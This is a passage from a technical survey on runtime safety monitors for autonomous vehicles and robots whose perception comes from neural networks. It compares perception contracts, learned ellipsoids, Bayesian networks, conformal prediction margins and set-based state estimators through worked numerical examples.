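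The safety proof assumes that $M$ contains every output. In the landing test, about one in 13 sampled outputs fell outside $M$, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. The support for these contracts therefore comes partly from a few dozen simulated runs.

Li and colleagues named computing the inverse as the key challenge for using contracts at runtime. In the same year, *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) avoided this computation by learning an inverse directly from data. In the paper, a quadcopter had to land on a pad whose position it estimated from camera images. The learned inverse took the quadcopter's state and the estimated pad position and returned a region meant to contain the pad. On test data, the region missed the pad less than 0.2% of the time.

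Miao and colleagues used the same approach for a simulated car following another. On new data, their learned set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They used it to correct the car's perception in 45 scenarios that had ended in a collision or a lane departure, and 33 of them then ended safely. In the other 12, the logs recorded true states outside the set. These failures don't contradict the three-line proof, which first assumes that the set contains the true state, but they show that the car can be unsafe when that assumption is false.

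*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the forward version by using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as a system settles towards its target. The resulting contract can show both that an aircraft stays within bounds and that it converges on its intended path.

### Sets and beliefs

Control engineers have computed sets of possible states since the 1960s. In *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, Witsenhausen (1968) considered linear systems whose disturbances and measurement errors lie in known sets. Witsenhausen defined the set of all states compatible with the outputs so far, and noted that it plays the role of the probability distribution in the statistical approach. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) showed that if the total "energy" of the disturbances and errors has a known limit, the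 set is an ellipsoid. Its centre follows the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard statistical estimator for such systems.

This field is now called set-membership estimation. *Contractor Filters* (Rohou, 2026) argues for it. A particle filter represents a probability distribution by a limited number of samples, so it can lose an unlikely state that turns out to be true. A set-based estimator keeps every possible state until the data rule it out. In Rohou's simulations, the sets always retained the true state, while the particle filter became less reliable when the measurements had a persistent bias or different places looked alike. But the simulated errors stayed within the limits the method assumed, including a limit on the number of outliers. An engineer can often take such limits from an instrument's data sheet. A neural network doesn't come with them, and a perception contract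 is an attempt to specify them.

A monitor can represent the possible true states in three ways, which are easy to confuse because their names overlap. A strict consistent set contains every state that is logically possible under the contract. A second kind of set contains the true state with a stated probability, such as 95%. The third, a *belief*, is a probability distribution over true states, given past actions and perception outputs. Miao and colleagues define their inverse as a strict set, while Sun and colleagues define theirs as a set that contains the true state with high probability.

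To see the difference, suppose the obstacle can be only 16, 20 or 22 metres away, and the network again reports 20. The contract allows this output at all three distances. The table gives made-up figures for how often the network reports 20 at each distance, and how often each distance occurs in light and in dense traffic. For each kind of traffic, the monitor computes the belief by multiplying the two figures for each distance and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

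| True distance | Chance of reporting 20 m | How often, light traffic | Belief, light traffic | How often, dense traffic | Belief, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 20% | 1% | 0.4% | 30% | 15% |
| 20 m | 60% | 49% | 59% | 35% | 51% |
| 22 m | 40% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 34% |

The strict set is $\{16, 20, 22\}$ in both kinds of traffic, so a car that needs 18 metres has to brake. The set leaves out likelihood, so a distance with a probability of 0.4% counts as much as one with 59%. This can make a monitor unusable. Scarbro and Mangal found that an earlier shield, which records only the possible outputs in each state, is sound but can be too conservative in practice.

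A set designed to contain the truth 95% of the time could leave out 16 metres, and the car would continue. When the network reports 20 metres, the true distance would be 16 in 0.4% of cases in light traffic but 15% in dense traffic, with the same network. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) builds such sets by conformal prediction and allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new controller alone can undermine the stated probability, because it changes which states the machine visits.

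The stated probability is also an average over all images, so it doesn't show where the misses occur. If one image in ten is foggy, the sets could contain the true state 99% of the time in clear weather but only 59% of the time in fog, and still reach 95% overall.

A belief records how likely each possible state is, so the monitor can balance an unlikely danger against a needless stop. Someone must then decide whether a 0.4% chance of being too close is acceptable. Computing a belief also requires estimates of the network's error rates and of how common each state is, but the belief doesn't record how uncertain those estimates are. The result could be 0.4% whether the engineers estimated the error rates from fifty images or from a million. Scarbro and Mangal address this by tracking a set of beliefs, one for each plausible combination of error rates.

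The statements $y \in M(x)$ and $x \in M^{-1}(y)$ are equivalent, so if a contract contains 92.4% of the outputs in a sample, its inverse contains the true state in exactly 92.4% of the same cases. Unless someone can prove containment, the coverage of a strictly defined set is known only from measurement, so in practice strict and probabilistic sets differ less sharply than their definitions suggest.

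### Who chooses the environments?

Containment applies only to the environments in $E$, which people have to choose. Miao and colleagues assume that domain experts will name the factors that matter most. The published analysis in the landing study covers brightness and sun angle, and omits similar work on fog and rain for lack of space. A contract that covers only brightness and sun angle gives no guarantee about a dirty lens.

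Outside $E$, the set can leave out the true state without any warning, as in the earlier example of blowing dust. Sometimes the set is empty, which proves that at least one assumption is false. For example, if the obstacle cannot be more than 100 metres away, the contract $[0.9x - 1,\ 1.2x + 2]$ allows no output above 122 metres, so no possible state is consistent with a report of 130. The assumptions can also be false when the set isn't empty.

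Containment also applies only to true states in $R$. As long as the monitor and the controller keep the car inside $R$, the condition applies again at the next step. If another driver cuts in and leaves less than the stopping distance, the car is outside $R$ and the proof no longer applies.

Engineers can include more environments, but the car must then keep a larger margin. With the original contract, the smallest possible distance is $(y-2)/1.2$, so a car that needs 18 metres may continue only if the network reports at least 23.6. Suppose that covering heavy fog as well requires the contract $M(x) = [0.5x,\ 2x]$. A report of 20 metres is then consistent with any true distance from 10 to 40 metres, and the car may continue only if the network reports at least 36. It has to keep this larger margin in sunshine too, unless the monitor can rule out fog.

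If $M(x)$ is the set of all outputs, containment holds for any network in any environment. The inverse is then the set of all states. It always includes the true state, but also one with an obstacle directly in front of the car, so the monitor would never let the car move. Sun and colleagues note that this set has an error rate of zero but is useless for control, which is why their training method penalises large sets as well as sets that miss the true state.

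## How is the set of possible states learned from data?

Engineers learn consistent sets from pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a true state and $y$ is what the perception module reported in that state. The true states come from a simulator or from equipment that the machine won't have in service, such as a motion-capture system in a test room.

### Learned ellipsoids

The inverse that Sun and colleagues learned for their landing quadcopter is a second neural network. Here $x$ is the landing pad's true position in three dimensions and $y$ is the vision software's estimate of it. From $y$ and the quadcopter's own state, the network computes 12 numbers. Three of them are the centre $c$ of an ellipsoid, and the other nine form a matrix $B$ that fixes its size, proportions and tilt. The set is

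$$\{x : \|B(x-c)\| \leq 1\}$$

In one dimension the ellipsoid is an interval. With $c = 20$ and $B = 0.5$, it contains every $x$ within 2 metres of 20. The quantity $g = \|B(x-c)\|$ is 0 at the centre, 1 on the edge and more than 1 outside. The centre can differ from $y$, so if the vision software tends to place the pad 10 centimetres too far left, the network can learn to shift the ellipsoid to the right.

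Counting misses would be the obvious way to penalise them in training, but a small change in the ellipsoid usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Sun and colleagues replace the count with a *hinge loss*, which rises steadily as the truth moves outwards:

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g-1}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the loss is 0 for a true position at $g = 0.8$, 1 for one exactly on the edge, and 2 for one at $g = 1.2$. Positions just inside the edge also have a positive loss, so training leaves a small margin.

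The penalty for size is $-\log|B^\top B|$, which equals twice the logarithm of the ellipsoid's volume plus a constant. Halving the volume reduces this penalty by about 1.4 whatever the ellipsoid's starting size, so training still rewards tightening a set that is already small. A constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of size relative to misses.

Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the learned set misses the truth. For $N$ independent training examples and any $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$,

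$$\text{miss rate} \leq \text{average training loss} + \frac{12L}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}} + \varepsilon$$

Here the loss on each example is capped at 1, $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and $L$ limits how fast $g$ can change with those parameters. The middle term is needed because the training loss is measured on the same examples used to train the network. A network with many parameters can fit those examples closely without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

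This term makes the limit useless for the network in the paper. The network's two hidden layers have 64 and 128 neurons, so the connections between them alone account for 8,192 parameters. The training set had 5,000 examples, so the square root is more than 1.28. Even if $L/\beta$ were only 1, the middle term would exceed 15, and a miss rate can never be above 1. At that ratio, reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. This network is small by current standards, and the term increases with network size.

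The real evidence is the low miss rate of 0.19% on new data, but the test flight had only about 300 measurements. If the true miss rate were 0.8%, a test of that length would still have about a 30% chance of producing at most one miss. The result therefore supports a true rate below 1% more strongly than a rate of 0.2%.

The same experiment shows how closely such a set depends on its training conditions. Most of the error arose because the vision software combined a camera image with a slightly newer position from the motion-capture system. When the researchers increased this lag by enlarging the camera's buffer from one image to five, the miss rate rose in steps to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. The network's inputs did not indicate the longer delay, so the ellipsoids did not grow to allow for it.

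### Sampling a Bayesian network

An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each weight instead. Miao and colleagues, whose work was online in an earlier version by 2024, use one to build the consistent set for a car following another. The network takes the perception output $y$. The monitor draws a random value for every weight, runs the network and records the state it predicts, then repeats this with new draws:

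$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N\}, \qquad x_i = f_{\theta_i}(y)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th draw of all the weights. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, the predictions spread out.

To collect data, the team ran a safe controller for three hours in the driving simulator CARLA, in 20 weather settings and on three lanes, one curving left, one curving right and one straight. This gave about 5,000 pairs, and the team used 80% of them for training. Each weight's distribution is a bell curve. Training adjusts its centre and spread to fit the data, while a second term in the training objective keeps it close to a standard bell curve. The network also learns to predict the weather because this improved its accuracy in training, but the monitor discards the weather prediction.

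The set's 91.2% coverage on test data must mean that the true value lay within the range of the samples that often, because the formula returns only finitely many points and a true distance of, say, 23.418 metres will almost never equal one of them exactly. The paper's plots also show the set as a shaded band. For a quantity like the distance to the car ahead, the range is what matters, because braking for the smallest sampled distance is enough if it is no larger than the true one.

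This makes the choice of $N$ part of the method. Suppose the network's uncertainty were exactly right, so that the true distance behaved like one more random draw. It would then be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$ values, and it would fall outside the range only if it came first or last. The range would contain it with probability

$$1 - \frac{2}{N+1}$$

which is 90.5% for 20 samples and 98% for 100. An engineer could raise the coverage just by drawing more samples.

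In practice the uncertainty isn't exactly right, partly because the spread comes only from the weights. More training data usually narrows the range of plausible weights, which brings the samples closer together even though the perception module is no more accurate and many true distances can still lead to the same report. Collecting more data can therefore make the set too narrow. Miao and colleagues state that their construction doesn't guarantee that the set contains the true state, and that any other data-driven method would have the same problem. They are right that containment can't be guaranteed in every case, but a fairly simple method can guarantee a rate of containment.

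### The conformal recipe

Sinha and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the threshold of an alarm. The same ranking argument can set the margin around an estimate. In the form that engineers use most, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe in detail, it has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that played no part in training. These are the calibration data.
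2. Compute a score for each pair. For distances, the simplest score is the size of the error, $s_i = |x_i - y_i|$.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$, sort the scores, and let the margin $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = (n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up.
4. In operation, use the set $[y - q,\ y + q]$.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 95%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the 95th smallest error sets the margin. Suppose that error is 6.2 metres. When the network reports 80 metres, the set runs from 73.8 to 86.2 metres, and a car that needs 75 metres to stop has to brake.

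The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration errors and the new error are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, counting from the smallest. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 96th or higher, which happens in 5 cases out of 100. The margin therefore holds with probability 95%, for any network and any pattern of errors. Using the 94th smallest error, which is about 95% of the way through the 99, would give only 94%, because the new error is itself one of the hundred.

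The guarantee holds even for inaccurate networks. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a model that fits the data poorly gets large, possibly infinite, sets. Too little calibration data can also make the sets infinite. With 18 calibration errors and a target of 95%, $k$ is 19, but there is no 19th smallest error, so the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ errors, which is 19 for a 95% target.

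The 95% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. They have only one, and its 95th smallest error may by chance be low or high. With 99 errors, the car's actual coverage lies between about 91% and 98% nine times out of ten. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest around 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. For a target of 90%, that typically keeps the actual coverage between 88% and 92%.

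Exchangeability can fail even if the weather and the network stay the same. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 99 errors in ten seconds, all on the same stretch of road and in the same light. Those errors are a poor guide to the errors on the next road, so calibration data should come from many separate drives.

### Choosing the score

The error $|x - y|$ is only one possible score. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that any method that reaches its stated coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction. An engineer who wants this guarantee can therefore choose only the score, which determines the size and shape of the sets.

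Calibration can repair the two earlier constructions. For the ellipsoids, the score can be $g$. If the 95th smallest of 99 fresh values of $g$ is 1.3, the monitor enlarges every ellipsoid by 30% in each direction, and the enlarged sets contain the true state with probability 95%. The number of parameters no longer matters, because the network was not trained on the calibration data. For the Bayesian network, the score can be the error divided by the spread of the samples. If the samples are generally too close together, calibration gives a large multiplier, which widens the sets.

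Another option is *quantile regression*, in which a network learns to output a low and a high estimate, such as values that the true distance should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. The score is how far the truth lies outside this interval, and it is negative if the truth lies inside. Calibration then moves both ends out or in by the same amount. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer this to scaling by an estimated spread, because the network learns the ends of the interval directly.

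No score can guarantee 95% separately for every possible input, a known result for which Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof. The exact same camera image almost never occurs twice, so the calibration data contain no evidence about a particular new image. The data are therefore consistent with any true state for that image, and a method that must be right in all those cases has to include nearly every possible state in its set. If distances range from 0 to 100 metres, its sets would have to average at least 95 metres in length.

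### Sets of labels

Some perception modules output a class label instead of a numerical estimate, so the conformal set is a set of labels. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* divides the taxiing task into 15 states, one for each combination of five positions across the taxiway and three headings.

A common score for a classifier is 1 minus the network's softmax value for the correct class. If calibration gives a threshold of $q = 0.9$, the set contains every class with a softmax value of at least 0.1. When the network gives the five positions values of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the set contains the first two. This works even if the softmax values aren't true probabilities, because the threshold comes from the network's scores on labeled images. If position and heading each have their own 95% set, the chance that both sets contain the true value may be as low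 as 90%.

This score gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it tends to cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely. An alternative score adds up the softmax values from largest to smallest until it reaches the correct class. In the example, the score would be 0.70 if the first position were correct, 0.90 if the second were, and 0.96 if the third were. In operation, the monitor adds classes in the same order until the total reaches the calibrated threshold, so the list is longer when the network is less confident.

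The researchers collected 5,500 images by placing a small simulated robot at random on a taxiway. They used 60% to train the network and 15%, or 825 images, for calibration, and tried targets of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher targets gave larger sets, which left the robot with fewer actions that were acceptable in every state in the set. The mix of positions changes once the robot drives itself, so they suggest calibrating, letting the robot drive under the shield to collect new images, and then calibrating again. They leave testing this to future work.

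### Margins that depend on the state

A single margin for all states can be too wide for some and too narrow for others. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 calibration images show a vehicle within 40 metres, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres. The other 100 show a vehicle further away, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 20 metres. A 95% margin is allowed to miss 50 of the 1,000. The near errors never exceed 2 metres, so all 50 misses come from the far images, which puts the margin at about 10 metres. This margin covers 95% of the images overall, but it is five times the largest error for near vehicles and fails for half of the far ones.

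Separate margins of about 1.9 metres for near vehicles and 19 metres for far ones would solve this. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* develops this idea for whole journeys, building on *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), an earlier version by the same team. The method divides the state space into boxes. For each recorded run, it keeps only the largest error in each box, because errors within a run are related and each run should count once. It then applies the conformal recipe to each box with its own miss rate $\delta_i$. If the $\delta_i$ add up to 5%, the chance that any margin fails at any point in a new run is at most 5%.

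A genetic algorithm chooses the boxes and miss rates. It starts with many random divisions, keeps the better half, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. It favours divisions with tight margins in the boxes that runs visit often and early, because early errors have more time to grow. The researchers use separate runs to choose the boxes and to set the margins, because otherwise the algorithm could pick boxes in which the recorded errors happened to be small.

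They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and its errors varied sharply from place to place. The team computed every state the car could reach, given the margins, and added up the widths of these ranges over 90 steps. With seven boxes, the total was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result from an existing method, which sets a separate margin for each time step. With only two boxes, the total was over 9, far worse than the existing method. The seven-box computation took 256 hours, while the existing method took 48.

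In a second test, a model racing car used a laser scanner to take a corner. The reachable area was almost the same for both methods, at 2.46 and 2.47 square metres, even though most of the large errors occurred near the corner, a pattern that seemed well suited to margins that vary with position. The new method could prove that the car stayed about 21 centimetres from the walls instead of 20, with margins that held in 97.5% of test runs instead of 94.6%. The evidence for state-dependent margins therefore comes mainly from Mountain Car and the simple arithmetic above.

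The team used these margins to verify systems before deployment, when a program can go through every state in turn. A monitor has a harder job because it doesn't know the true state and so doesn't know which margin applies. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a solution for classifiers that also works here. The monitor tests each possible state against *that state's own* margin and keeps the ones that pass:

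$$\{x : |x - y| \leq q(x)\}$$

Suppose the network reports 35 metres, and the error margin is 1.9 metres for true distances below 40 metres and 19 metres for those from 40 metres up. The set of possible true distances then consists of two ranges, 33.1 to 36.9 metres and 40 to 54 metres. This set is found by inverting a perception contract, which gives the allowed outputs at true distance $x$ as $M(x) = [x - q(x),\ x + q(x)]$, where $q(x)$ is the margin. The set contains every $x$ for which $M(x)$ includes 35.

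Choosing the margin according to the reported distance takes less effort, but it can exclude the true distance. A report of 35 metres would give a range of only 33.1 to 36.9 metres and miss a vehicle that is really at 50. Here the mistake would only make the car brake early. If the network were unreliable at close range instead, the same method could exclude a car 30 metres away that the network had placed at 45.

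Testing each state against its own margin also gives 95% coverage for near vehicles and for far vehicles separately, so total coverage stays at 95% for any mix of the two, as long as the errors within each range stay the same. With the single 10-metre margin, coverage would drop from 95% to 80% if the share of far vehicles rose from 10% to 40%.

Setting a separate threshold for each state requires more calibration data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) points out that a class with fewer than $1/\delta - 1$ calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, so every set includes it. The taxiing study has 825 calibration images, an average of 55 for each of its 15 states. That would be enough for separate thresholds at 95% coverage, which need 19 images per state. At 99% coverage they need 99, so with 55 per state the monitor would have to include all 15 states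 every time.

### When two distant states look alike

A car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 36 metres appears as wide in an image as a lorry 2.55 metres wide at 51 metres. A network that can't distinguish the two may report 51 metres for both. The constructions handle this ambiguity differently.

| | Learned ellipsoid | Bayesian network | Conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5,000 training pairs in Sun and colleagues, plus a test set | About 5,000 pairs in Miao and colleagues, including the weather | At least 19 fresh pairs for 95%, preferably about 1,000 |
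| Shape | One ellipsoid, which may be off-centre | Separate points, read as a range | An interval around the report, a list of labels, or several pieces |
| Access to the perception network | Outputs only | Outputs only | Outputs only, plus softmax values for labels |
| Guarantee | A limit too loose to use | None | The chosen rate, if the data are exchangeable |
| Car at 36 m or lorry at 51 m | One interval over both, or one of them left out | May settle between them | At least 36 to 66 m with a single margin |

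All three need only the network's outputs, so engineers can add them to a module bought from a supplier. Computing limits by verifying the network itself requires its weights.

If training minimises squared error, it pushes each network sampled from the Bayesian network towards predicting the average of the true distances that go with a report of 51 metres. With cars and lorries equally common, that average is 43.5 metres. The samples may then cluster around a distance where there is never a vehicle, and their range could exclude both true distances.

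Other scores produce sets with gaps. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the smallest valid sets, on average, come from scoring each possible state by how unlikely it is given the input. Such a set can include distances near 36 and 51 metres but leave out those in between. The exact likelihoods are unknown, so a model has to estimate them. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (2022) instead draws random samples from a model, puts a ball around each, and uses calibration to get the right coverage. This would also turn Miao and colleagues' points into a set with volume and guaranteed coverage, though the balls have to be very large if the samples cluster in the wrong place. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) reports much smaller sets when there are several separate possibilities, but no advantage over existing methods in standard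 problems with only one.

A 95% set can also leave out the car altogether if cars are rare enough, just as it could leave out the 16-metre obstacle in light traffic. Using a separate margin for each distance range prevents this, because the set must then include at least 95% of the vehicles in the range around 36 metres, however rare they are.

Gaps in a set don't always affect what the machine does. A car that brakes for the nearest possible obstacle behaves the same whether the set of possible distances is the whole interval from 36 to 51 metres or just its two ends. The gap does matter for a drone that could be on either side of a pillar, because an ellipsoid that covers both positions also covers the pillar. The monitor would then treat a collision as possible even when the drone is safely to one side.

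## How do earlier observations narrow the set?

Each set described so far comes from a single perception output. Miao and colleagues' monitor, for example, makes a new set from every camera image and discards the previous one. But a car that was at least 20 metres from an obstacle a tenth of a second ago can't be 15 metres from it now unless the gap closed at an average of at least 50 metres per second. A monitor that keeps its last set and has a model of how the car moves can rule out states that the newest output alone would allow.

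### Predict, then intersect

Let $X_{t-1}$ be the previous set and $u$ the action the machine took. The monitor first works out where the machine could be now by applying the motion model $f$ to every state in that set. Motion is never entirely predictable, so $f$ also takes a disturbance $w$, such as a gust of wind, from a known range $W$:

$$P_t = \{ f(x, u, w) : x \in X_{t-1},\ w \in W \}$$

It then keeps only the predicted states that fit the new perception output $y_t$:

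$$X_t = P_t \cap M^{-1}(y_t)$$

In the earlier contract example, a report of 20 metres was consistent with any true distance from 15 to 23.3 metres, so a car that needed 18 metres had to brake. Suppose the monitor's previous set was 20 to 24 metres and the gap has since shrunk by between 1 and 2 metres. The obstacle is then at least $20 - 2 = 18$ metres away and at most $24 - 1 = 23$. Intersecting this with the range from the report leaves 18 to 23 metres, and the car can continue. (Here the 18 metres include the 2 metres by which the gap may shrink before the next check. Braking itself takes 16.)

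The table follows the same car over two more images.

| Predicted distance | Network reports | Range from the report alone | Range after intersecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 23 m | 20 m | 15 to 23.3 m | 18 to 23 m |
| 16 to 22 m | 24 m | 18.3 to 27.8 m | 18.3 to 22 m |
| 16.3 to 21 m | 18 m | 13.3 to 21.1 m | 16.3 to 21 m |

A monitor without memory would brake at the first image, while one with memory brakes at the third, when the obstacle may be only 16.3 metres away, which is still far enough to stop. At the second image, the lower limit comes from the report and the upper limit from the prediction.

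The true state stays in the set as long as the assumptions hold at every step. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (Niazi, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear systems with bounded noise, and the argument works for any motion model. Suppose $X_{t-1}$ contains the true state. The machine then moves according to $f$ with some disturbance in $W$, so the new true state is in $P_t$. By containment it is also in $M^{-1}(y_t)$, so it is in the intersection. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The first set must contain the true state, but it can be very large.

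Containment is the weakest of these assumptions because a learned set contains the true state only at a measured rate. A miss affects one image if the monitor has no memory, but with memory it can also affect the images that follow. Suppose the true distance is 17 metres when the monitor's set is 18 to 23 metres. The gap shrinks by 1.8 metres, to 15.2, and the monitor predicts 16 to 22. The network's next estimate is 15.2 metres. That estimate alone gives a range of 11 to 18 metres, which contains the true distance, but its intersection with the prediction is 16 to 18 metres, which doesn't. The prediction step can bring the true distance back into the set because it widens the set. If the gap had shrunk by only 1 metre, the true distance would have been 16 metres, just inside the prediction.

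### When no state is left

Suppose the monitor predicts a true distance of 18 to 23 metres and the network reports 30 metres. The contract allows that report only for true distances from 23.3 to 34.4 metres, so the two ranges do not overlap. As with a single report, the empty intersection proves that at least one assumption is false.

Earlier observations make this test much stricter than it was for single images. Without a prediction, the contract ruled out only reports above 122 metres, but with a prediction of 18 to 23 metres, it rules out any report below 15.2 or above 29.6 metres.

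An empty set doesn't show which assumption failed. The contract may not cover the current lighting, the gap may have changed faster than the motion model allows, or an earlier report may have removed the true distance from the set. A constant error may never empty the set. With the network that overestimates every distance by 20 metres, a true distance of 60 metres gives a range of 65 to 90 metres. As the car approaches, each new range overlaps the prediction, so the intersection is never empty, but it never contains the true distance.

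When the intersection is empty, the monitor needs another set to continue with. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, go back to the last readings that agreed. They simulate a factory that locates each worker with both a radio tag and a camera. If the two positions have differed by more than 5 centimetres at any time in the last half second, the monitor stops using them and assumes the worker could have walked at top speed in any direction from the last agreed position. A robot stops if a worker may be about to cross the virtual fence around it.

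In the distance example, this would mean ignoring the report of 30 metres and keeping the prediction of 18 to 23, then 16 to 22, then 14 to 21. The car would soon have to brake. Ignoring the new report is safe if it is wrong, but the old set may be wrong instead. Suppose the network had reported 14 metres, which the contract allows for true distances from 10 to 16.7. This also conflicts with the prediction, and a monitor that ignored it would let the car continue towards an obstacle that may be 10 metres away. Keeping both ranges until later images show which is correct would be safer.

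Balakrishnan and colleagues have better reason to trust the old position, because two different systems had agreed on it. From 1,000 simulated one-minute runs, they conclude that, with 95% probability, a worker is within 0.8 metres of the measured position whenever the two systems agree. However, the simulated radio made only random errors, so the two systems were unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

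### Distance and speed together

Earlier observations can also bound a vehicle's closing speed, which no single image shows. Suppose a monitor has determined that a vehicle was 60 to 64 metres away ten steps ago and is 40 to 44 metres away now. If the closing speed was constant, it was between 1.6 and 2.4 metres per step.

Together, these two ranges allow combinations of distance and speed that the observations rule out. If the vehicle is now 44 metres away, a closing speed of 2.4 metres per step would mean that it started at 68 metres, which the first observation excludes. The possible combinations form a slanted parallelogram with half the area of the rectangle that the two ranges describe. Because of the slant, new information about distance can also narrow the range of speeds. If a second sensor shows that the vehicle is at least 43 metres away, the parallelogram limits the closing speed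 to 2.1 metres per step, while the rectangle still allows 2.4.

A convenient way to store such shapes is a *zonotope*, which consists of a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_1, \dots, g_k$:

$$\{c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_k g_k : -1 \leq \xi_i \leq 1\}$$

The parallelogram has its centre at 42 metres and 2 metres per step, and two directions, $(2, -0.2)$ and $(0, 0.2)$. To predict with a linear motion model, the monitor applies the model to the centre and to each direction, then adds the disturbance's directions to the list. Intersection is harder because two zonotopes can overlap in a shape that isn't a zonotope. A *constrained zonotope* solves this by adding linear equations that the $\xi_i$ must satisfy, and it can represent any bounded shape with flat sides and no dents.

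The lists of directions and equations grow at every step, so the monitor has to replace the set with a simpler one that contains it. In one example, *ZETA* (Rego, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a software library for this kind of estimation, reduces a set with 47 directions and 15 equations to one with 4 directions and 2 equations. The simpler set still contains the true state, but it also includes some states that the data had ruled out, which can cause an unnecessary intervention.

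### Interval observers

An *interval observer* tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Instead of intersecting two ranges, it takes a weighted average of their ends. Suppose the network's error is at most $V$ metres and the gap again shrinks by 1 to 2 metres per step. With a lower bound $a$, an upper bound $b$ and a current report $y$, the bounds for the next step are

$$a \leftarrow (1-L)\,a + L\,(y - V) - 2, \qquad b \leftarrow (1-L)\,b + L\,(y + V) - 1$$

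The constant $L$, called the gain, sets how much weight the report gets. With bounds of 20 and 24 metres, a report of 21 metres, $V = 3$ and $L = 0.5$, the new bounds are 17 and 23 metres. Intersecting first would have given 18 and 23, because it uses the higher of the two lower limits, while the observer averages them.

The bounds enclose the true distance for any $L$ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the factor $1 - L$ is negative, so raising the old upper bound would lower the new one, and the true distance could fall outside the bounds. But correct bounds can still be too wide to be useful. With $L = 0$, the observer ignores every report, and the range widens by 1 metre per step indefinitely. For positive $L$ in this range, the width settles at $2V + 1/L$, which is 8 metres in this example. Xiang (2021) states the general problem in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical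 Systems*: the conditions that make the bounds enclose the state don't stop them from drifting apart.

For a distance that the network reports directly, the formula shows that the width is smallest at $L = 1$, when the observer uses only the latest report. Interval observers are more useful for quantities that no sensor measures. In *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) simulated one car following another, and their observer bounded both cars' accelerations without measuring either. In this paper and in Xiang's, the neural network is the controller rather than the perception module, so the observer also has to bound the network's output. Lan and colleagues do this by solving optimisation problems, which took 6 milliseconds per step on average for a small network.

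Averaging also keeps the lower bound below the upper one whatever the sensors report, so an interval observer never produces an empty set. Lan and colleagues therefore check separately whether each new reading falls inside the range the observer predicted. In one simulation, the position data from the car ahead was wrong by up to 5 metres. A check on the controller's output missed the fault because the output barely changed, but the check on the predicted gap caught it. However, the simulated sensor noise was at most 0.001, far smaller than a camera's errors. Under the contract in the distance example, a prediction of 18 to 23 metres is compatible with any report from 15.2 to 29.6 metres, so a 5-metre error could easily go unnoticed.

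### Lists of possible states

Some monitors divide the machine's situation into a finite number of states, like the 15 combinations of position and heading in the taxiing task, so a set of possible states is just a list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tracks the *belief support*, the list of all states with non-zero probability. After each action, the method lists every state the machine could have reached and crosses out those that could not have produced the new observation. This predict-and-intersect step requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

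Carr and colleagues use the list for a *shield*, a runtime filter that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe. The shield needs an action that is safe for every state on the list, and there may be none even if each state is safe on its own. Suppose a plane is near one edge of the taxiway, but the list includes states near both edges. The plane must steer right if it is at the left edge and left if it is at the right edge, so no single action is safe for both states.

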